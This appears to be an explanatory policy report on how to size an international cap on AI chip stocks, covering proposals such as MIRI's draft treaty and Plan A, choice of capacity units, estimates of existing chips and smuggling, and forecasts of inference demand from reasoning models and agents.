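# How to Size an International Cap on AI Chips When Demand for Inference Is Growing

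## What a cap on AI chip stocks is and why its size matters

A stock cap on AI chips is a limit on the total chip capacity that a country, or the world, may hold at one time. No international agreement contains one today. The idea comes up because several groups want governments to slow or halt the development of more capable AI, and chips are the easiest part of that work to count. They are expensive and specialized, a handful of companies make them, and a leading AI system needs thousands of them. But the same chips run the AI services people already use, and those services need more computing every year, so whoever sets the cap in a treaty has to guess how much more they will need.

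### Chips, training and inference

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built to do the many multiplications that AI models require. Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are the best-known kinds. Because chips differ so much in speed, analysts usually count them in H100-equivalents (H100e), each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, defines that capacity as 990 trillion operations per second in a 16-bit number format.

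These chips are used mainly for training and inference. In training, a developer creates a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well, which can occupy a large data center for months. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions or carry out tasks. Engineers measure inference in tokens, the small pieces of text, often shorter than a word, that a model reads and writes.

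Reasoning models and agents have pushed token counts up. Reasoning models produce long hidden working before they answer, so a reply of two hundred visible tokens may take several thousand in all. Agents use even more tokens. An agent is a model running in a loop, where it might open a file, run a program, check the result and try again, and each turn of the loop requires another call to the model. The number of chips needed for inference can therefore grow quickly even when the number of users barely changes.

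Most AI chips can be used for both training and inference. A data center operator can switch them from serving customers to training a new model largely by changing the software, and an inspector cannot tell from a count of chips which they are being used for.

### Limits on stock, production and use

A stock cap limits how many chips are in data centers at any one time, while a production limit restricts how many factories make each year and determines the size of the stock only gradually. Suppose chips last five years and the world holds 10 million H100e, evenly spread by age. Factories must then make 2 million a year just to replace what wears out. If a treaty allowed 4 million a year, the stock would climb toward 20 million (yearly output multiplied by lifetime) and stay there. A negotiator who picks a production limit is therefore also picking the eventual size of the stock.

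A limit on use restricts what operators do with their chips, but not how many chips there are. It might forbid training runs above a certain size, or require companies to use a set share of their computing to serve customers. If inspectors could verify use perfectly, there would be little safety reason to limit the total. The case for a stock cap is that inspectors may be unable to do this, or that a government might one day expel them and keep the chips.

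### What the main proposals imply for chip numbers

The most detailed legal text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until it can be built safely, which they think could take decades. They want to preserve access to today's AI applications in the meantime. They accept that their agreement would forgo useful capabilities, impose costs on industry and give up the American lead, but argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction outweighs these drawbacks.

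Their main limits are on how chips are used. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. The ban would cover training runs for models already well behind the frontier, such as the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which Scher and colleagues estimate took about 4 × 10^24 operations. To enforce the limits, the coalition would locate existing chips, track new ones, and prohibit any concentration of more than 16 H100e outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost roughly $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many.

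The threshold of 16 applies to each cluster, so a country could hold any number of chips as long as its large clusters were under inspection. Sixteen H100s running at their full rated speed would need two years to perform 10^24 operations, so a cluster that escapes monitoring is too slow to matter much by itself. A million H100e would do the same work in about 17 minutes. No real training run is spread that widely or runs at full speed, but the gap is so large that the size of the monitored stock offers almost no protection under this scheme, and verification has to provide it instead. The draft implies allowing roughly as many chips as inference on permitted models requires, but it gives no estimate of that number.

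The annotated treaty draft is a related proposal, since the book's two authors lead MIRI. It has the same 16-H100e threshold, gives countries 120 days to move larger clusters into declared facilities, and adds a lower ceiling of 10^23 operations for further training of existing models. Its drafters call their numbers best guesses that need more study. If Anyone Builds It also recommends letting chip factories continue under monitoring, because the chips would bring large benefits. Chip sales between member countries would be approved by default. Chip-making equipment would face stricter rules, because a factory keeps producing chips for many years and a country could build up an industry and then leave the treaty.

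The same notes describe a fallback. If monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, governments could ban the production of new AI chips altogether. The drawback given is the loss of the value those chips would have produced in uses other than AI research and development, which the notes do not estimate. Such a ban would in effect cap the stock at whatever the world owns on the day it starts, and the stock would then decline as chips wear out. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, finds that the world's AI chip capacity has grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70 percent of the stock at any moment is less than a year old, so the stock would decline slowly for several years and then steeply.

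Plan A would let AI development continue under joint control. It comes from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a year-by-year scenario in which the United States and China strike a deal in 2029 and companies in several countries then scale up "slowly and safely together." Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026), who announced the scenario in July, present it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, government action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

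Of the proposals discussed here, Plan A comes closest to a cap on the stock of chips, though its cap would rise. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a blog post whose author wrote some of the scenario's text, the two governments would take joint control of the supply of new chips, locate an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them into licensed data centers that each side could audit. They would then raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, at the same rate. A later post, *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also mentions a compute ceiling common to all companies. Buteau's summary of the plan describes limits on how fast countries may deploy new computing, with governments auctioning the permits.

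Plan A also treats moving too slowly as a danger, which affects how tight a cap should be. Astral Codex Ten gives several reasons. Arms control agreements tend to collapse after a few years or decades. With more than a decade to work, a cheating government could use the 1.5 percent of chips that nobody found to build something dangerous. And as chips and algorithms improve, a dangerous model needs less hardware, until no one can monitor it. A tight cap that made the agreement unpopular could make it collapse sooner.

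*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, objects that the plan is thorough about making computing visible to governments and about each side's power to destroy the other's computing, but contains no decision procedures. A cap would need them, both to set the ceiling and to agree on when to raise it.

### Where the politics stands in late 2026

Support for slowing down has grown inside the AI industry, though not yet in the White House. On July 28, 2026, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called Pacing the Frontier, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to set the pace of automated AI development (Willison). Fortune (2026) called the wording careful and slightly vague, and The Decoder noted that the signatories did not call for a stop or a pause.

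In September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further and argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must slow how fast they improve their models so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly agreed, and Hürriyet Daily News lists Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind among the supporters.

President Donald Trump rejected the idea a day later. *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026) quotes him as saying that the United States leads China and that he wants to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins." He accepted that some regulation was needed but gave no specifics. David Sacks, who co-chairs a White House advisory council, told the executives that they were free to slow down on their own. House leaders of both parties wanted some kind of action but offered no concrete steps.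 *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) judged significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely before a major incident. *The case for an AI speed limit collapsed in a weekend* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that Amodei himself conceded that a verifiable limit between the United States and China might be out of reach.

Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Washington on September 25. They agreed to continue a dialogue on AI and to discuss a way of notifying each other of incidents. Mills (2026), in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*, reports that they made no binding commitment. China's position is also an obstacle. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will refuse any pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. This is a particular problem for a stock cap because the simplest formula, freezing each country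 at its present holdings, would keep China in second place.

The closest thing to a chip quota now in force is a US export rule from January 2026 that limits sales of certain advanced chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule would let China buy up to 850,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips (CNAS 2026). The rule is one government's limit on its own exports, and it doesn't restrict the stock of chips in the US or China's domestic production.

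### Why the size of the cap matters

The need is the chip capacity required to serve forecast inference demand at a stated price and model quality. Headroom is the cap divided by the need. If the need is 10 million H100 equivalents (H100e), a cap of 8 million gives a headroom of 0.8, and some users who would have bought inference at the uncapped price cannot get it. Prices rise or providers ration access, and the losses fall on hospitals and small firms as readily as on trivial uses. A cap of 20 million gives a headroom of 2 and permits 10 million H100e more than customers need. That surplus could go to training and AI research, which the agreement was supposed to restrain.

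Both errors are plausible. CNAS (2026) reported in May that renting an H100 costs more than it did several years ago, although computing prices normally fall fast as better chips arrive. A strict limit would tighten a market that is already short without a cap. On the other side, Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* warns that conditions built up during a slowdown could make AI progress much faster if the deal collapsed. A large stock of permitted chips is an obvious candidate for such a condition, even if those chips were serving customers until the day of the collapse. Headroom near 1 does not remove that risk.

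Growing demand makes a cap hard to size. Capacity that multiplies by 3.3 each year doubles in about seven months, which is less time than most treaties take to negotiate. If the need is growing at close to that rate, a cap that was right when talks opened could be half of what is required by the time countries sign. Long-range estimates are also imprecise. CSIS's *Securing Full Stack U.S. Leadership in AI* projects that data center expansion will require 80 to 160 million H100e by 2030, but it bases that range on what suppliers could deliver and leaves a forecast of economy-wide demand to future research.

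The need for chips also depends on the agreement. Under MIRI's draft, models would stop improving much, and demand for them might level off as they age. Under Plan A, models would keep improving, and each improvement would open up more tasks worth paying for. A demand forecast made for one agreement therefore shouldn't be used for the other.

A negotiator who wants a defensible number has to work through roughly these steps:

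1. Choose a unit of chip capacity and count the chips that already exist, including those that owners may be hiding.
2. Forecast how many tokens people will want at a stated price and model quality, with an honest range of error.
3. Convert the tokens into chips, allowing for better hardware and software and for busy hours.
4. Estimate what a shortfall would cost the economy.
5. Estimate how much danger the safety slack would add, given how well inspectors can check what chips are doing.
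6. Set the headroom by weighing those two costs against each other.
7. Decide whether the cap stays fixed or rises, and who may change it when the forecast turns out to be wrong.

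## Choosing the unit and counting the chips that already exist

A cap could limit the number of chips, their combined operations per second, their memory bandwidth, the electricity they draw, or an index that combines several of these. The choice makes little difference when countries sign, because each unit can describe the same stock of chips, but it starts to matter when a new generation arrives. This is because chips improve at different rates on each measure, and owners will replace their old chips with whichever new ones give them the most computing under the cap.

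### Chips and operations per second

Inspectors can check the number of chips more easily than any other quantity, but it is the worst measure of capacity. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), raw performance per chip has grown about 1.6 times a year since 2015, so a cap on the number of chips would let computing capacity quadruple in three years. Capacity can also jump within months. Broadcom, which makes Google's TPUs, shipped about 65 percent more in its third fiscal quarter of 2026 than in its second, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the rise in their computing capacity at 100 percent, because the newer chips were more powerful. A limit on the number of chips would also push designers toward ever larger ones. Nvidia's B200 already joins two pieces of silicon in one package, so a treaty would have to specify whether it counts as one chip or two.

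Setting the cap in operations per second solves most of this problem. A chip that is twice as fast uses up twice the allowance, so a cap in H100e sets the same limit on total computing speed whatever the mix of chips. In Epoch AI's sales records, for example, one AMD MI300X counts as 1.3 H100e and one of Google's older TPU v5e chips counts as 0.2.

The result still depends on the number format. Halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's speed, and developers now often run models in 8 or 4 bits. A cap defined at 16 bits, as in the annotated treaty draft, would not count any extra speed that a designer added at 4 bits. US export rules use total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's trillions of operations per second by the bits in each operation and takes the highest result across formats. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how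 governments could enforce AI agreements, mentions this measure as an alternative to plain operations per second. But a chip that doubles its speed by halving precision keeps the same score, even though it may serve many more users. An H100, for example, scores about 15,800 at either 16 or 8 bits. Epoch AI thinks developers have already captured most of the easy gains from lower precision, so this problem should shrink.

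### Why operations per second are a poor guide to inference

A model answers a request in two stages. During prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once. The chip does a lot of arithmetic on each piece of data it fetches from memory, so speed depends mostly on operations per second. During decode, the model writes its reply one token at a time. For every token, the chip must fetch the model's parameters and a stored record of the conversation so far. It does little arithmetic on each piece, so much of its computing power sits idle while it waits for data.

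Operators can reduce the waiting by serving many users together, because the chip then fetches the parameters once for all of them, but it still has to fetch each user's conversation record separately. Agents have very long records because the tokens they accumulate at each step become the input to the next (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*, Nvidia blog). Large models also run on many chips at once, which exchange results for every token, so slow connections between chips delay the reply.

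Nvidia's H20, a chip made for the Chinese market under US export limits, counts as only 0.15 H100e in Epoch AI's records but has more memory bandwidth than an H100. Under a cap in H100e, an owner could install nearly seven H20s in place of one H100 and get far more decode capacity. If the cap were binding, it would encourage every designer to build such chips. A cap based on processing speed could also overstate a newer system's decode capacity. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* compares two generations of Nvidia racks, the GB200 and the newer GB300. The GB300 performs 1,080 quadrillion operations per second at 4-bit precision, against 720 for the GB200, but both have memory bandwidth of 576 terabytes per second. A cap in 4-bit operations would count the GB300 as one and a half GB200s, although the two would write tokens at similar speeds whenever memory is the bottleneck.

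A cap on memory bandwidth would hold decode capacity fairly steady from one generation of ordinary GPUs to the next, while prefill capacity kept rising. But the usual bandwidth statistic covers only high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacks of memory placed beside the processor. *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the HBM bandwidth shipped has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, but points out that Groq and Cerebras build memory into the processor itself. Groq's chip has no HBM and moves 150 terabytes per second, more than ten times as much as a B200, so a cap on HBM bandwidth would allow an unlimited number of them. Counting on-chip memory as well would close that gap, but it would also include the small caches on ordinary GPUs, which are very fast but can't hold a large model.

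Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, published in November 2026, combines operations per second with memory and communication between chips to avoid choosing a single measure (Li, 2026, *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*). Nine days later, Li applied the index to the world's chips and found that agentic inference capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity, measured in 8-bit operations per second, had grown 2.6 times (*AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*).

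Both growth figures come from Epoch AI's estimates of chip sales, not from counts of chips in use. One weights sales by 8-bit speed and the other by the index. The headline doesn't specify whether "capacity" means the chips sold in a given period or all chips sold to date. The 2.6 figure fits either meaning, because sales have been growing about 2.5 times a year and a stock built from such sales soon grows at nearly the same rate. The difference matters more for the 4.6 figure. If it describes sales, inference capacity across the whole stock probably grew more slowly, since older chips still made up part of it.

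Dividing 4.6 by 2.6 gives about 1.77, so a given amount of computing speed came with 77 percent more inference capacity than a year earlier. A cap fixed in H100e would keep loosening for inference as owners replaced their chips. That may be acceptable or even desirable, because training a large model depends more heavily on operations per second, and the cap would restrain it while letting companies serve more customers. But the cap wouldn't fully separate training from inference, because some training now consists largely of inference, with the model making many attempts at a problem and learning from the ones that succeed.

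A cap written in the index would hold inference capacity steady. Owners would then have to switch off chips whenever they installed better ones, and an owner who wanted to train models could choose chips with high speed and poor memory, which would presumably score low. The index is also very new and comes from one research group. Negotiators would have to fix its formula in an annex, and a new chip design could then make it as misleading as HBM bandwidth is for Groq's chip. It is probably more practical to write the legal limit in H100e at a stated precision and use the index to estimate how much inference that limit will support.

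### Electric power

Power is attractive as a unit mainly because outsiders can check it. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites reliably detect facilities above 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100e. Smaller sites are harder to tell from ordinary buildings, though inspectors could still read a declared site's electricity meter.

But chips do more with each watt every year. Epoch AI gives the improvement both as roughly 40 percent a year and as a doubling every 2.7 years, which works out to 29 percent a year. Figures for OpenAI's data centers support the lower end. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) shows that between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, their power rose from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts and their capacity rose from about 100,000 to 1.7 million H100e, which is about 34 percent more capacity per watt each year.

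Inference per watt has improved much faster. Citing a test by the firm Artificial Analysis, Nvidia says its GB300 racks run up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as its Hopper chips, which include the H100. Koparkar reports that the next system, Vera Rubin, delivers up to 30 times the throughput per megawatt of the GB300 on agentic work. These are a vendor's best cases, and Nvidia made the Vera Rubin measurements itself, so typical gains are likely to be smaller. Even if Vera Rubin's real gain were a tenth as large, a power cap would let inference triple in a single generation of chips.

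A power cap also has to specify whether it covers only the chips or the whole building. Epoch AI lists an H100 at 700 watts, but a 10-megawatt facility with 10,000 of them has 1,000 watts for each, including cooling and other equipment. If the cap applied to the whole building, an operator with more efficient cooling could install more chips.

### The same cap in two units

Suppose a country holds one million H100s, which draw about 1 gigawatt with cooling, and negotiators agree to freeze this stock. They can write the cap as 1 million H100e or as 1 gigawatt. On the first day, both caps permit the same chips.

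This example assumes that each year new chips deliver 30 percent more operations per watt and 77 percent more inference per operation, and that after three years the country has replaced its whole stock with the newest model. Operations per watt are then 2.2 times the starting level (1.3 × 1.3 × 1.3), and inference per operation is 5.5 times the starting level. Under the H100e cap, the country still has 1 million H100e, which now draw about 455 megawatts, and it can run 5.5 times as much inference as at the start. Under the power cap, it can install 2.2 million H100e and run 12 times as much.

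The table adds two more units under the same assumptions, with performance per chip growing 1.6 times a year.

| Cap on the first day | Permitted stock after three years | Permitted inference, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million chips | 4.1 million H100e | 23 times |
| 1 gigawatt | 2.2 million H100e | 12 times |
| 1 million H100e | 1 million H100e | 5.5 times |
| The same stock in index units | 0.18 million H100e | no change |

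The 77 percent gain comes from a single year and may not last. If it fell to 20 percent a year, inference would grow by a factor of 1.7 under the H100e cap and 3.8 under the power cap. The power cap would still permit 2.2 times as much inference as the H100e cap, because the ratio between them depends only on operations per watt. Replacing chips more slowly reduces growth under both caps. If the country used half of its allowance for new chips and kept old ones in the other half, inference would grow under the original assumptions by a factor of 3.3 with the H100e cap and 6.6 with the power cap.

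### How many chips exist

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents (H100e) by the end of 2025. By coincidence, the five largest designers had also shipped about 20 million physical chips by then, so a figure of 20 million could refer to either unit.

Not all of those chips were running. About 16 million H100e were operating at the end of 2025 if data centers take one quarter to install what they buy, or about 12 million if they take two. The estimates differ by 4 million H100e, more than twice the capacity of the largest known AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI puts at 1.5 million. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and it had cut that to weeks by the end of the year. However, Nvidia may record a sale when it ships to a server maker, well before a data center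 receives the chips, so the delay between sale and operation could be longer than the installation time.

The best guide for 2026 is the growth in sales. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. Broadcom's TPU shipments alone reached 2 million H100e in its third fiscal quarter. The world's stock tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100e were sold that year. If sales grow 2.5 times again, roughly 33 million more would be sold in 2026, bringing the total sold to about 53 million by the end of the year. With the same installation delays, between 33 and 42 million of them would be operating. This is an extrapolation, and Epoch AI's looser estimate that capacity grows two to three times a year would put the total sold at 40 to 60 million.

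The average growth rate of 3.3 times a year since 2022 is now somewhat too high for forecasting, because it includes 2023, when quarterly additions were growing about sixfold a year. If the extrapolation above holds, the stock will grow about 2.7 times in 2026 and double in eight or nine months.

The estimates are more precise for some manufacturers than others. For Nvidia's H100 and H200 sales in the last quarter of 2024, Epoch AI's 90 percent range runs from 15 percent below the central estimate to 17 percent above it. For Google's TPU v6e in the same quarter, the range runs from 32 percent below to 39 percent above. For Huawei's Ascend 910C in early 2024, it runs from half the central estimate to double it, and Epoch AI warns against taking the Huawei ranges too literally. China's domestic production is therefore among the least certain parts of the count.

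### Who holds them

According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72 percent of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. These shares of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 come to about 14 million for the United States, 2 million for China and 4 million for everyone else. Epoch AI derives the shares from customs and production records, which show where chips arrived but not who controls them. American companies own data centers abroad, and Chinese companies rent foreign capacity, so a treaty has to specify whether a chip counts toward its owner's country, its user's country or the country where it is located.

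Smuggling makes China's share especially uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of China's total. Replacing the median with either end of the range gives China between 1.6 and 2.9 million H100e, roughly 8 to 15 percent of the world's stock. Trade statistics support the suspicion of smuggling but don't establish the amount. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

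Sales records also don't show where every chip is. Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. It matched only 15 percent of all chips to specific facilities, although that search covered only large sites. A treaty would have to fill the gaps with declarations, and governments' incentives to be truthful would differ. If a country's allowance equals what it declares, China gains by declaring its smuggled chips and any country gains by exaggerating. Inspectors can catch exaggeration by asking to see the chips. But a country that expects inspectors to restrict whatever they find has a reason to hide chips, which is much harder to catch.

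### The counting date

Old chips have little effect on the baseline if the unit is H100e. According to Epoch AI's records, Nvidia and Google sold about 1.6 million H100e in 2022 and 2023 combined. If owners had scrapped all of those by the end of 2025, the total would be only 8 percent lower. Counted as physical chips, the same sales come to about 3.2 million, or 16 percent of the total. Retirement will matter more as the much larger purchases of 2025 and 2026 age. Owners can put stored chips back into service, so inspectors would need to see a retired chip destroyed before allowing a replacement.

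The date of the count has a far larger effect. At the end of 2026 the stock is probably growing by almost 4 million H100e a month, so delaying the count by half a year would raise the baseline by about 60 percent.

If negotiators announce a future baseline date, every chip bought before it adds to the buyer's allowance for as long as the treaty lasts. Companies already want more chips than they can get, and factories can't expand quickly, so a rush to buy would mainly raise prices and shift chips toward the richest buyers. A baseline that counts chips sold would reward companies for filling warehouses with chips they have no electricity to run, while one that counts installed chips would lead them to rush installation and keep obsolete machines plugged in.

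A baseline date in the past removes the incentive to rush to buy chips, but it can put the cap far below what countries already own. A treaty signed at the end of 2026 with a baseline of 20 million H100e from the end of 2025 would require owners to shut down roughly 60 percent of the chips sold by then. Negotiators could avoid this by using the past date only to divide the cap among countries and basing the total on a forecast of need. Last-minute purchases would then not increase a country's share, though China would still start with only about a tenth of the total.

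## Forecasting demand for inference and how wrong forecasts have been

If negotiators base the world total on need, they will need a forecast of demand for inference one, three or five years ahead. Recent forecasts of chip sales have come within about 25% of actual sales. Forecasts of token use have been off by factors of two to more than a hundred, and were usually too low.

### Price and model quality

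People buy more inference when the price per token falls and, at any given price, when models improve. A forecast that the world will want 100 quadrillion tokens a month in 2030 (a quadrillion is a thousand trillion) therefore means little unless it includes the expected token price and model quality.

The same budget can buy very different numbers of tokens, depending on the model. Apple lets some of its software engineers spend up to $300 a day on tokens, according to reports that Epoch AI cites. That buys about 5 million output tokens (tokens the model writes) from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, or about 25 million from Kimi K2.6, a cheaper model from the Chinese company Moonshot.

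Price forecasts depend on what the forecaster holds constant. Gartner (2026), a market research firm, holds model size constant and expects the cost of running a model with one trillion parameters to fall by more than 90 percent between 2025 and 2030, or about 37 percent a year. Prices for a given level of ability have fallen much faster, by about 90 percent in 18 months, according to The Business Engineer's *The Shape of The AI Economy*, which summarizes a mid-2026 report by the research group Exponential View. One reason is that developers keep getting the same results from smaller models. A forecaster could reasonably hold ability constant under MIRI's draft agreement, but under Plan A they would also have to guess how good each year's models will be.

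Token counts measure use, which can fall short of demand. Anthropic has cut quotas during peak hours, so some of the tokens its customers wanted were never counted. Anyone who extrapolates from use during a shortage will underestimate demand.

### Extrapolating token counts

The simplest way to forecast demand is to extend the trend in past token counts. Google has published the most useful series. It processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in May 2024, 480 trillion a year later and 3.2 quadrillion in May 2026 (Pichai, 2026, *I/O 2026*). The monthly total grew nearly 50-fold in the first year and about 7-fold in the second.

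The growth rate depends heavily on the starting month. Google's traffic more than doubled in June 2025, to 980 trillion tokens, and The Decoder's *Google processed nearly one quadrillion tokens in June, doubling May's total* suggests that a switch to reasoning models was a large part of the reason. Traffic grew 6.7 times in the year from May 2025, but the growth rate measured from June was only about 3.6 times a year.

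Extrapolating the same series by even a few months would have produced large errors. In October 2025, Google (2025) reported 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, more than 20 times the level a year earlier. The investor Tunguz, in *Is Token Consumption Growth Slowing Down?*, compared the last three figures and concluded that growth was slowing. Extending the 20-fold annual growth for seven months would have given about 7.5 quadrillion tokens in May 2026, more than twice the actual figure. Extending the slower pace from June to October 2025 would have given about 2.1 quadrillion, a third too low.

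Google's traffic from outside developers, whose software sends requests directly to its models through an API, has grown more steadily. It rose from 7 billion tokens a minute in the third quarter of 2025 to nearly 32 billion a year later, growing roughly 40 to 60 percent each quarter, according to figures collected by Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

Estimates of token use worldwide are much less certain, and those for 2026 differ by a factor of six. Epoch AI cites an Exponential View estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter, or about 5 billion a second, and puts growth at around tenfold a year. The Business Engineer reports that Exponential View's figure was above 30 quadrillion a month by mid-2026, 14 times the level of a year earlier. Kindig (2026), in *AI Token Demand is Shattering Forecasts*, put the total at about 11 quadrillion a month in July.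 Goldman Sachs, in *AI Agents Forecast to Boost Tech Cash Flow as Usage Soars* (2026), forecasts 120 quadrillion a month by 2030, 24 times the 2026 level, which implies that the 2026 level is about 5 quadrillion.

Growth on a single platform can be misleading too. Kindig notes that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, grew from 5 trillion to 25 trillion tokens a week in six months. But figures from the venture capital firm a16z imply that OpenRouter handled only about an eighth as many tokens as OpenAI's API in late 2025, and a small platform can grow by taking customers from others.

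The need for chips can grow more slowly than the number of tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size grows by a factor of 3.4 each year. If the number of tokens has really grown tenfold, the difference must have come from smaller models, better software, fuller use of chips or a shift of chips from training to inference.

### Building up from users

A forecaster can instead start with people and their work, as Epoch AI did for software engineers, who use AI more intensively than most other workers. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. If they sent the models 25 tokens for each one they received, the average employee used about 1 million output tokens a day. Apple's $300 limit would allow 5 million or 25 million a day, depending on the model.

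The world has about 30 million software engineers, and in a 2025 survey 47 percent of developers used AI daily, which suggests about 14 million daily users. They would use around 14 trillion output tokens a day at Meta's average, or about 350 trillion at Apple's limit with the cheaper model. Epoch AI gives this range as 200 million to 4 billion tokens a second.

The upper figure is roughly 20 times the lower one, and the choice of model accounts for a factor of five. The range does not account for uncertainty about the number of engineers, which could be from 20 million to 50 million. Apple's figure is a limit that many engineers may never reach, so the upper end is probably too high for current use. The lower end may be too low, because Meta's average includes employees who write no code and the survey is more than a year old. The calculation leaves out every other occupation.

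Goldman Sachs based its forecast on tasks such as booking travel or handling a customer service call. Its analysts simulated agents doing these tasks, counted the tokens used and combined the counts with forecasts of adoption. They expect 12 percent of knowledge workers to use agents in 2030 and 37 percent in 2040. They forecast that token use will grow 24-fold between 2026 and 2030, or by a factor of about 2.2 a year.

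Tenfold annual growth over the same four years would multiply tokens by 10,000, so the two methods' forecasts for 2030 differ by a factor of about 400, even from the same starting point. Goldman Sachs' slower growth depends largely on its assumption that 12 percent of workers will use agents in 2030. If twice as many did, its estimate for business use would roughly double.

### Revenue, capital spending and electricity

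Companies report revenue more carefully than tokens, but the same dollar can appear in several companies' accounts. When a customer pays $100 for a coding tool, the toolmaker may pay about $60 to the model's developer, which may pay about $30 of that to a cloud provider. According to The Business Engineer, Exponential View removed this double counting and estimated that customers were spending on generative AI at an annual rate of $175 billion in mid-2026.

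At an average API price of about $2 per million tokens, $175 billion a year would buy roughly 7 quadrillion tokens a month, about a quarter of the 30 quadrillion that Exponential View counts. Free services, such as Google's search summaries, and companies' use of their own models probably account for much of the difference. Revenue is therefore a better guide to paid demand than to total demand.

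Estimating token demand from revenue also depends on the assumed price. Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in one quarter (Deutscher, 2026, *Anthropic's quarterly revenue jumps to $17B, losses grow ahead of IPO*). That would be 8.5 quadrillion tokens at $2 per million tokens, but only 1.7 quadrillion at $10.

Capital spending reflects what buyers expect and what suppliers can deliver. Exponential View projects that large cloud companies and newer firms that rent out AI chips will spend about $848 billion in 2026, up from $459 billion in 2025. S&P Global (2026), which interviewed 163 vendors, expects annual AI infrastructure revenue to grow from $337 billion in 2025 to $1.2 trillion in 2030, or about 28 percent a year. That is far slower growth than in any of the token forecasts, partly because each dollar buys more inference every year.

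Spending also covers chips for training and research, which anyone forecasting demand for inference has to subtract. Their share could be large. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, expected the leading AI company to devote only about 20 percent of its computing to outside customers by 2027.

Forecasts of power are also a poor guide to tokens, because inference per watt changes so quickly. They are more useful as a check on the number of chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, prepared for a scenario about Europe's future in AI, put the world's AI data centers at about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026.

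### What reasoning models and agents add

Total use is the number of users multiplied by the tasks per user, the calls to the model per task and the tokens per call. Reasoning models mainly increase the tokens per call, while agents can increase the tasks per user, calls per task and tokens per call all at once.

The testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google reasoning model, used about 17 times as many tokens as its predecessor (The Decoder). But average replies only roughly tripled in length between early 2024 and late 2025, according to a study of OpenRouter traffic that Kindig cites, even though reasoning models came to handle around 60 percent of tokens.

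These figures can be consistent because reasoning models use so many tokens per request. If each reasoning request takes 17 times as many tokens as an ordinary one, reasoning models can account for 60 percent of tokens with only about 8 percent of requests. Moving all the other requests to reasoning models would then increase total token use about sevenfold, even with no new users. This is a rough calculation from one model's multiplier, but it suggests that the switch to reasoning models was far from complete.

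The same study found that requests have grown longer too, with users sending four times as much text in each one. Epoch AI reports that requests on OpenRouter average about 6,000 input tokens and 800 output tokens. For coding agents, the average input is around 25,000 tokens, and a session can run to several hundred thousand.

If an agent rereads its whole record at each step, doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the tokens it reads. Suppose each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record. Over 90 steps, the agent reads 1,000 tokens, then 2,000, and so on up to 90,000, for a total of about 4.1 million. Over 180 steps, the total is about 16.3 million.

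In measurements reported by The Business Engineer, a coding conversation of several turns used about 3,390 tokens, while an agent used 4.17 million on a coding task, about 1,200 times as many. At those rates, 10 million people who each gave an agent one coding task a day would use more tokens than a billion people who each had ten coding conversations a day.

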